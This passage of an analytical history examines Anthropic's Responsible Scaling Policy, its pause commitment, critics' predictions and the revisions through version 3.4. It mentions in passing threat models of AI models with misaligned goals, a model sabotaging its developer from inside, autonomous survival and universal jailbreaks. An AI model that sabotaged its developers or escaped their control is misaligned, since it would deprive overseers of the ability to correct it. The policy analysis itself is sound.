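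In October 2024, version 2.0 partly addressed Wasil's concern. It required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the dangerous thresholds, and to act as though the model had crossed them if it could not. But it also dropped tests specified in advance, which were central to Wasil's idea of a clear commitment. Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether Anthropic's argument for a model was good enough.

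Greenblatt also became pessimistic about fixed tests, writing in a later comment on the dialogue that companies were unlikely to commit in advance to specific tests they could not game. He thought they might instead commit to letting an outside group examine all the evidence, including internal information, and publicly state how large the risk was.

### What became of the IOU

Anthropic still had not defined ASL-4 when it published version 2.0. It wrote that it was working on the capability thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards and would add them later. It expected that a model able to dramatically speed up AI research would need security beyond ASL-3, strong enough to protect the model's weights from governments.

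Anthropic also changed the deadline. It had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, but now it promised to assess such a model against the "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it. Another passage made the same assessment a condition for training models above the ASL-3 thresholds, but the rule on pausing required only that ASL-3 security was in place and sufficient for the model. It was therefore no longer clear that the lack of an ASL-4 definition could stop a training run. Anthropic did not mention this in its list of the most notable changes.

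In early 2025, a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* disputed Hubinger's hopeful account. If even Anthropic had not added requirements for ASL-4 after about a year and a half, the commenter saw no likely way to get good policies from most companies before very powerful AI arrived.

Anthropic partly fulfilled its earlier promise on 31 March 2025, when version 2.1 of its policy set out three thresholds above the one for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

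| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would need |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance by bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class bioweapons team | ASL-4 security and deployment measures, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
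| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar case |

Anthropic defined AI R&D-5 numerically. It estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of such progress in one, or roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35).

These are much clearer than the early guesses in version 1.0, but Anthropic said almost nothing about the safeguards. It described ASL-4 security only as protection against theft by states and left the deployment measures for a future update.

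In the same version, Anthropic openly dropped the commitment to define each level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat groups, so the old rule added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It would also describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as it could, and always before training or deploying a model that reached it.

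The explanation is reasonable, since a model might become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at biology, and a single ASL-4 would fit it badly. But the change removed most of the advance warning. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have begun planning for ASL-4 while its models were only reaching ASL-3. The new rule allowed the company to wait until a model was about to cross the next threshold before specifying the necessary security, which could take years to build.

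Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. A critic wrote that the policy still did not publicly define ASL-4. Hubinger called this false, replying that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both and found it was not an ASL-4 model.

Hubinger was right that the thresholds existed, though AI R&D-4 was an odd example because version 2.1 had required only ASL-3 security for it. But a rule for pausing also needs a condition for resuming. If Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-4, Anthropic would have known it needed stronger safeguards but would not have published what they were.

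Greenblatt's forecast cannot be clearly judged right or wrong, because it applied only if ASL-3 had not been triggered within two years, and Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution after about 19 months. He had also wondered whether the ASL-4 rules would be ready before ASL-3 was triggered. The ASL-4 thresholds were ready less than two months beforehand, but the specific safety measures he had hoped for were not.

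In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, it acknowledged that the higher safety levels were still largely undefined.

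## Whether observers in 2023 expected Anthropic to keep the promise

A clear rule would have stopped training only if Anthropic obeyed it while its competitors kept training. Few people in 2023 said outright whether they expected Anthropic to do so. Most wrote about whether the policy made a pause more likely, or whether anyone should rely on a company to police itself.

The prediction market that put the chance of a month-long pause at 35 per cent came closest to an answer, but that figure combined the chance that Anthropic's safeguards would fall behind its models with the chance that the company would then keep its word. If bettors thought the first was 50 per cent likely, they must have thought the second was 70 per cent likely (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35). If they put the first at 40 per cent, they must have put the second at almost 90 per cent. Someone who trusted Anthropic completely could still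 have bet against a pause if they were sure its safeguards would be ready in time.

### Two supporters with ties to Anthropic

Paul Christiano thought the policy created urgency and made a pause more likely. He put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 per cent. He also thought that very good policies of this kind could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold if companies implemented them effectively, but wrote that his main concern was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

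Christiano did not want to leave any company to supervise itself, though he did not accuse Anthropic of insincerity. He expected voluntary commitments to lack adequate oversight and thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to offer. He considered Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy much better than nothing, but would have preferred effective independent oversight. He also thought outsiders would need audits before they could be confident in the company's security, and as far as he knew, nobody had worked out how to do them.

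He saw a reason why even a sincere developer might hesitate to stop. If Western companies alone paused large training runs while chipmakers kept improving their hardware, developers could catch up faster afterwards, and work might move to countries with laxer rules. He was discussing a pause across the West, but the argument is stronger for a single company, because its nearest rivals could continue. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made a similar argument in 2026, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

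Christiano knew the policy better than most commentators, but he was partly judging his own work. He had helped develop the general framework, and Anthropic had consulted him on its autonomy tests. He was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the board would have had to consult him before weakening the promise.

Holden Karnofsky opened his October 2023 essay by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Her brother, Dario Amodei, was Anthropic's chief executive.

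Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built very powerful AI soon and on the path they were then following. He would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause. But many people thought such risks were far-fetched or manageable, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He hoped they could all agree that certain test results would justify stopping, even if they would never agree to stop immediately. They could tighten the conditions later. He therefore called responsible scaling policies a "robustly good compromise".

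He wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves, and he did not argue that companies would keep such promises without supervision. He feared that badly designed regulation with enough loopholes would work as an honour system, and that the people most concerned about risk would drop out of AI development while the least concerned raced ahead. The same worry applies to a voluntary pause, because one company adopts and enforces it by itself.

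Some of his readers rejected any compromise. One wrote that if someone wanted to kill her, she would not negotiate over how many limbs to give up. Another thought Anthropic would take the precautions it considered sensible and "pause when they think it's a good idea". This second reader's complaint was that Anthropic could keep its promise by doing little more than it would have done anyway, not that it would break the promise.

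### Doubts about any company's promise

Simeon Campos, also writing in October 2023, objected that the design of responsible scaling policies allowed "overselling while underdelivering". He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and about ten months helping to write AI standards. He argued that a company could adopt a weak version of the ambitious ideal ARC Evals had described and still enjoy the ideal's reputation, and that its defenders could always say the first version would improve. Campos asked for an example of an industry that had made such improvements within five years, and wrote that aviation had made them over decades and after many crashes.

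He thought the framework lacked the basic steps of risk management. A company would normally first state how much risk it was willing to impose, for instance a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity. It would then search systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure was, and add safeguards until the remaining risk was below the limit. The American nuclear regulator, for example, required reactor designs to keep the frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

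Anthropic had set no such limit. It said an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, but didn't say whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos pointed out that if a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. The same vagueness would make it harder to tell whether Anthropic had broken its promise.

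Campos had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Their answers were several times higher than 1 per cent and went up to 5 per cent. The survey was informal and limited to people he knew, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion. Anthropic had already chosen its ASL-3 safeguards but was still working out how to measure biological risks. Campos asked whether the company would ever stop for two years and throw out its plans for ASL-3 if that work produced an alarming number.

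He did not answer that question directly, but given AI companies' track record, he did not expect them to adopt ambitious policies "without government intervention". He mainly blamed competition, because a company that restricted itself too much would hurt its chances against its rivals. He suggested that companies promise to follow much stricter rules if every other large developer did the same, with reliable enforcement and the government's approval. This would have helped a sincere company that feared being overtaken, but it would not have made a dishonest company more trustworthy.

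Campos was harsher about how people promoted the policies. He called the name "responsible scaling" misleading and proposed "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He also disliked the escape clause in ARC Evals' framework, under which a developer might continue because others were more dangerous. He argued that every company could use the clause, since every company thinks it is one of the good ones. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

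One commenter replied to Campos that they both considered the current policies insufficient but disagreed about how much time was left. The commenter expected many more chances to regulate AI as it became economically important, so a weak first step could lead to stronger ones. Campos thought the risks might become serious too soon for that.

Nate Soares put more weight on what companies did than on what they wrote. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he was glad that companies had begun to name conditions for pausing. But he expected every company to say that it was being careful enough, and he wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each one posed. Unlike most critics, he also asked what would happen if a leading company kept its promise and stopped while smaller groups were not far behind.

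His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the companies' submissions more closely, described Anthropic as "aspirational about security". It lacked the decades of experience that older technology companies could cite, and could mostly point to its support for stronger controls. Gray drew no conclusion about a pause, but weak security was the main thing that could have forced one, so his remark was a reason to think that the promise would be tested.

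### Charges of dishonesty

That month, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported milder measures to protect their influence. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misled others was lying, whatever the motive. They called Christiano the "loudest silence" and said that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium sound like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

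The evidence for this was mostly private conversations that readers could not check. The claim about silence also soon became outdated, because Christiano published his assessment on 24 October, after the essay went online, and Karnofsky published his three days later. Christiano wrote that pausing immediately would probably be safest in an ideal world, although he thought it defensible to continue with a good enough plan. Karnofsky was blunter and wished for a worldwide pause.

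The most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe denied that supporting a second-best policy was dishonest. Someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because $15 is more likely to pass. This is a good answer as long as the campaigner doesn't hide that they prefer $20.

Leahy and Gabe accused the policy's supporters of concealing what they wanted everyone to do, which is different from accusing Anthropic of planning to ignore its own rules. If anything, an executive who secretly wanted all AI development to stop should have found it easier to honour a pause. But readers who accepted the accusation had less reason to trust any public statement from these supporters, including the promise.

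Another commenter, who did not share all of the essay's pessimism, explained why its writers distrusted Anthropic in particular. The company had just accepted the promise of $4 billion from Amazon, the commenter wrote, which gave it a big incentive to put its "thumb on the scale" and say it had not reached ASL-3. Even people who sincerely intend to stop can read an ambiguous test in the way that lets them continue. When Anthropic faced ambiguous results in 2025, it did apply the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but it already had them ready, so it did not have to pause.

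### Trusting the company and trusting the rule

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, separated these two kinds of doubt in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in December 2023. He wrote that he was evaluating Anthropic's policy "as if I do not trust you", because other companies might copy it, the people carrying it out would be under great pressure, and those with ultimate power over them were probably untrustworthy. He thought a policy that worked only in trustworthy hands could still help, but he called such trustworthiness "a hell of an assumption".

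He gave Anthropic considerable credit for sincerity because he thought its employees were clearly worried about the risks and it had made burdensome commitments, particularly on security. He was impressed by the promise to arrange its finances so that it could pause, and saw signs, which he did not describe, that the company had begun to do so. He also thought the months Amodei had spent on the policy were better evidence of sincerity than words alone.

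Yet he ended by calling the companies' policies "ultimately all cheap talk" until the companies filled the gaps and made the policies enforceable. The two judgements are compatible. Anthropic gave evidence of its intentions in 2023 by spending time and money on the policy. But the promise to stop would require no sacrifice until a model triggered a pause, and by then the company might have different leaders, investors and competitors.

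Mowshowitz was most suspicious of the points where Anthropic would have to make a large sacrifice under pressure. He thought it could be far too tempting to dismiss a warning as a false alarm, though he accepted that people would avoid raising alarms if nobody could cancel them. He wanted the company to delete a model's weights automatically if the model unexpectedly crossed into ASL-4, because shareholders or the government might block the deletion if the company's leaders stopped to discuss it.

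### The press, the summit and the ratings

People who learned about the policy from news reports might not have known that it could require Anthropic to stop training. VentureBeat's launch article, *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, included an interview with Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. It explained the safety levels, wrongly giving their range as ASL-0 to ASL-3, and reported that Anthropic wanted to direct competitive pressure towards solving safety problems. It did not mention the pause, which was how Anthropic meant to do this.

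McCandlish acknowledged the conflict of interest. He said that because Anthropic both released and tested models, there was "a temptation to make the tests too easy". He presented the board's approval of changes as a protection against this. This protection was limited, since the board was responsible for the same company, but the remark shows that Anthropic's founders had thought about the problem critics were raising.

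A week before the Bletchley summit, Jared Kaplan told City AM that he hoped competitors would adopt similar policies, so that they would all compete to make AI more reliable. The newspaper described Anthropic's policy as a set of "responsibility commitments".

In his remarks at the summit, Amodei addressed the substance of the promise without using the word "pause". He advised other companies to tell their staff clearly that missing a safety deadline would directly affect whether the company could continue training models. At Anthropic, he said, several teams had needed to hire many more people "to have a reasonable chance" of finishing the ASL-3 measures before the first ASL-3 model arrived. In effect, he was telling governments that the company might not be ready in time. His account of the hiring is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders took a pause seriously than any general statement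 about responsibility, because a company that did not intend to follow the rule would not have needed to hurry.

Amodei also called such policies a prototype for regulation and said they were not meant to replace it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz quoted, found this very helpful. Ord thought the policies could turn out to be empty promises if they were substitutes for regulation, but he saw a much stronger case for them as prototypes. On that view, the promise could be useful even if Anthropic eventually broke it, as long as governments had acted by then.

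Academic assessors gave Anthropic the best score of the six companies they compared before the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023), in a review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, checked the companies' policies against 42 practices recommended by the British government. They gave two points for each practice a company met and one for each it might have met. Anthropic got 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 each, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

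Anthropic did especially well on responsible scaling because it was the only one of the six companies with a published policy. In their comments on the scores, the reviewers mentioned preparations for a pause only when discussing OpenAI, which had not yet said whether it would make any. They also found that no company met the recommended practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case.

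The score measured how closely a company's statements matched the government's list, so a company could have earned full marks for a promise it did not intend to keep. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's follow-up to the review, examined Anthropic's policy in more depth and called it a "commendable first step" that fell short on several of the government's recommendations. Gray, who compared the Leverhulme ranking with his own, thought a meaningful evaluation would also have to consider companies' track records, but in October 2023 Anthropic's policy was five weeks old and had no track record.

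### A divided but closely connected group

At one extreme, a person sharing the launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote "Yay Anthropic for making good commitments", and at the other, Soares gave every company an F. Observers disagreed less about whether a voluntary promise was enough. Christiano, Karnofsky, Campos and Mowshowitz all wanted governments to do more, and Amodei said he did too. They differed mainly on whether policies like Anthropic's would make regulation easier, by showing how it might work, or give politicians an excuse to do nothing. Christiano said he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had believed they would make regulation harder.

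Most of these people belonged to a small community that wrote on the same two forums and commented on one another's drafts. Hubinger, who defended the policy while working at Anthropic, had spent three years at MIRI, where Soares worked. Campos thanked Akash Wasil and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, for feedback on his critique. Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Leverhulme ratings, later wrote the detailed comparison of versions 1.0 and 2.0.

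These observers understood the policy unusually well because of their connections, but they were not a representative sample of experts. Anthropic's investors and customers also said very little in the debate, though their patience would have affected how long the company could stay paused.

### What they said later

At the start of 2025, a commenter looked back at Hubinger's essay *RSPs are pauses done right* and found it mostly reasonable. The commenter's main criticism was that it didn't plainly say voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The commenter thought the title would be roughly right only for policies that governments enforced, ideally through international regulation. Hubinger replied that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as possible, since it was the second step in his hopeful scenario.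 The commenter agreed but still found the title misleading.

Karnofsky changed his position more openly. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that Karnofsky now considered making specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Mowshowitz also noted that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made its original commitments.

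In a 2026 essay, Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He added that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. This overstates how clearly version 1.0 gave that warning, since its emergency clause would not have covered ordinary competition.

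Some observers believed the promise because of what Anthropic's staff told them. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees called the policy an explicit commitment and said he should hold the company to it. They contrasted it with any vaguer promises Anthropic might have made about not advancing AI capabilities. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent over the years. Another commenter disagreed, citing Karnofsky's 2023 essay and a later report in which he promoted "if-then commitments". The 2023 essay gives both commenters some support, because Karnofsky strongly favoured conditional pauses but did not assure anyone that Anthropic would carry one out.

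Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said in 2026 that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's 2026 post asked where he had called it empty in advance. The question was fair, because failures often seem obvious in hindsight. Campos put his prediction in writing within six weeks of the policy's launch.

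## How the commitment was applied, revised and withdrawn

From 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a general duty to pause training. During that time the company rewrote the duty once and narrowed the security standard on which the duty depended. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic never paused training because of the duty.

### The first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0 and reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step.

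These lapses were minor, and Anthropic's decision to report a delay of only three days suggests that it took its rules seriously. But the policy was easy to follow in 2024 because the company's models were still well below the thresholds, so the review could not show how Anthropic would behave once compliance became difficult.

Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the policy more flexible. Version 2.0, published alongside the review, removed the autonomy threshold, the only numerical ASL-3 trigger. Anthropic had decided that a model able to do software tasks lasting two to eight hours did not need ASL-3 safeguards, so it made that ability a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster security work.

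Anthropic replaced it with a much higher threshold for automating AI research. To reach it, a model would have to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. In practice, this left the ability to help with biological and other weapons as the most likely reason for a pause.

### What version 2.0 required when safeguards were late

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Version 2.0 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures instead. These could be quicker or simpler but had to give the same level of assurance. For a released model, Anthropic could block certain answers or have a weaker model handle one subject. For security, it could store the weights on an isolated network that it used for nothing else. The two officers had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term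 Benefit Trust, but did not need their approval.

If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. This was stricter than version 1.0, under which senior staff would have met to decide whether to delete them.

The duty to pause applied to the next model. Anthropic promised not to train another model as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until it had put that security in place and established that it was sufficient. It would monitor the new model during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and stop if the new model became as capable as the earlier one.

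Suppose Anthropic has just finished model A and cannot rule out that it would help people make biological weapons. It has also started a 120-day training run for model B, which will use four times as much effective compute. If the chips and techniques stay the same throughout, B reaches A's effective compute on day 30. If the required security is ready by then, B's training continues without a pause. If the security isn't ready until day 150, training pauses for 120 days and finishes on day 240. Meanwhile, A can stay on its isolated network.

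Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month. In this example, B could catch up with A before anyone had established that A needed better security.

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause before any model became too capable for its containment measures, and planned tests to give early warning of this. Version 2.0 still made the safeguards a condition of training models above a threshold. But its only procedure for stopping a training run compared the new model with an existing one, so Anthropic might have built its first dangerous model before stopping any run.

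A footnote also made explicit that ASL-3 security was enough for training to continue, even if the protections against misuse were not ready. Version 1.0 had only implied this.

### May 2025

Anthropic first applied the higher standard in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution for the release of Claude Opus 4. It later wrote that it had done this alone and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. It mentioned no delay to training or release.

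On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic changed what ASL-3 security meant. Version 2.0 had promised protection against most theft by employees, with an exception only for "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. These were the people best placed to steal a model. The standard still covered employees without such access.

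Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, was more likely to allow this than theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal a model, so they did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, Anthropic was more worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside than about theft.

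This argument has some merit, since an attacker without special skills is more likely to find a jailbreak online than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But a single thief could publish the weights, giving everyone an unguarded model. The argument also fits badly with the pause clause, which version 2.2 left unchanged. Under that clause, only a lack of security could stop training, yet Anthropic was now playing down the danger that this security was meant to prevent.

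On its website, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. Karnofsky's 2026 account suggests it was more significant. He recalled that staff had disagreed about the goal. Some thought the company had to stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without its main new measure, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

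If the stricter reading was correct, Anthropic was not ready for ASL-3 in May 2025 and had to pause, find an interim measure or amend the standard. It amended the standard. The clause probably never came closer to stopping a training run, although version 2.0 was vague enough that Anthropic could have argued it already complied.

### Whether the clause ever caused a pause

Anthropic almost certainly never paused scaling under the commitment. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company described a situation in which one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, and wrote that this "has not yet arisen". That would have been false if Anthropic had ever stopped for its own safeguards while its competitors kept training.

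The evidence against a pause is indirect. A pause of a few days could have escaped notice, and Anthropic did not have to announce one. Under version 2.0, it promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. If it trained such a model without releasing it, it expected to share the test results with the government instead of the public. But critics had been saying since 2023 that the clause would never have any effect, so Anthropic had a strong reason to mention any pause.

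Karnofsky believed that Anthropic had made its models more resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks than it would have without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because of the policy. Other teams then had to build the filters into the products, keep their cost down and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he thought it showed that a policy could get a large company to finish a job that involved many departments.

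He was less sure about security, the part of the policy that could stop training. He thought it was good that the company had built up its security staff and skills, but he worried that it had focused on preventing the theft of model weights and neglected more mundane protections that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky gave the threat of a pause little credit for the policy's successes. He thought the policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who put that goal at risk met resistance. His account supports the idea that the policy acted as an internal forcing function, but it also suggests that a public target without a pause attached might have had much of the same effect.

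### Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole policy. Anthropic explained that it had once expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the company would apply its own safeguards and also use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. By the time it reached the highest levels, it hoped to be working with governments on protections that no company could build alone.

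The thresholds turned out to be unclear, and models reached a point where Anthropic could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous. Anthropic could still adopt safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic counted as a success for policies like its own. But it saw little progress at the US federal level, where politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky added that nobody had come close to passing a law that required specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause in certain circumstances.

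Finally, Anthropic feared that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which called its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from the national security community.

That example makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. SL5 is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers when a target is their top priority. In version 3.0 itself, Anthropic recommended security roughly in line with SL4, even for models that could automate AI research. SL4 would still have been very hard to reach, but RAND had not called it impossible.

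Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so they were easy to meet. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is a point in its favour, since few outsiders could have told that a technical standard was too low, while everyone could see that the pause clause was gone.

The first two reasons are weaker arguments for dropping the clause than the third. They explain why a pause by Anthropic might not have persuaded anyone else to stop. But in 2023 the company had promised to pause partly so that it would not build a dangerous model with inadequate protection, and that reason did not depend on what Congress did. To justify withdrawing the clause, Anthropic also had to claim that the world would be less safe if it stopped and others did not.

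### Karnofsky's account from inside

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change that February, three months before the company activated ASL-3. He wanted to fix what he saw as flaws in the design, and said the rewrite was not a response to a sudden rise in risk or to a recent disappointment with politicians.

The flaw that most worried Karnofsky was that the next set of thresholds required ASL-4 security, strong enough to keep out state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down so much that it had effectively paused.

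He thought this hurt preparations. ASL-3 had been a hard but achievable target, and people had worked on it urgently. With ASL-4, the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

The commitment also affected how the company judged its own models. Everyone knew declaring a threshold crossed could do Anthropic great damage, and Karnofsky doubted the public would gain much from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. GovAI gave a similar explanation of the company's motives.

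His admission about the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer, but his assurance that nobody gave in to it is harder to rely on, since he took part in the work and outsiders could not check the judgements. Those judgements were also becoming less clear-cut. Two weeks before the withdrawal, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

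A company can relieve this kind of pressure by removing the penalty for an unwelcome finding or by letting someone else make the finding. Anthropic mainly removed the penalty. It took some steps towards outside review but left the final decisions with its own executives.

Karnofsky had broader objections to pausing alone. He did not think the situation resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would stop if it could trust the others. He believed some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He thought that if Anthropic stopped and tried to raise the alarm, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thought a company at the front of a race was in the best position to propose a draw.

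He could imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and had described them in a private document that he might adapt for publication. But he had little confidence that anyone could turn them into a rule that would still look sensible when it applied.

### What replaced the clause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Like the old policy, the industry recommendations match stronger protections to more dangerous models, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

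Anthropic puts its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it failed to meet it. By April 2026, it had achieved two of the first goals: launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how its data retention rules affected its safeguards. Both were useful first steps, but much easier than meeting a security standard.

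Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. An outside expert must review the report if it covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information readers would need to judge it. Karnofsky thought this requirement should ideally start earlier.

In version 1.0, published in 2023, Anthropic refused to treat the danger from other companies' language models as an excuse for the danger from its own. A new rule reverses this position and lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the ground that rivals would impose much the same risk anyway. If it does, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve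 the report. This gives the trustees a veto, which they never had over changes to the pause clause, although the board could amend this rule too after consulting them.

The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

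| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
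| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| One is close behind with weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out, and it probably describes the usual situation. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about all of them. A single reckless competitor would also release Anthropic from the second commitment. Karnofsky thought the appendix had fairly little effect either way, and said he had avoided stricter wording because it might force a costly pause that nobody believed in.

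Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the appendix's conditions and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This addition gives no test for when Anthropic would pause, and Anthropic could comply with it by considering a pause and deciding against it.

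Version 3.2 let the trustees request outside reviews and gave them a say in who carried them out. Before version 3.4, Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all regular staff. It now only has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with some of the most sensitive material removed.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics could cite Anthropic's own statements. At the start of version 2.0, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Employees had told outsiders to hold the company to that commitment. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that it had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It had made that promise in 2023 knowing that others might not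 stop.

Some people had stopped believing in the commitment long before. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder about Karnofsky, who seemed to be shirking responsibility for the lack of regulation.

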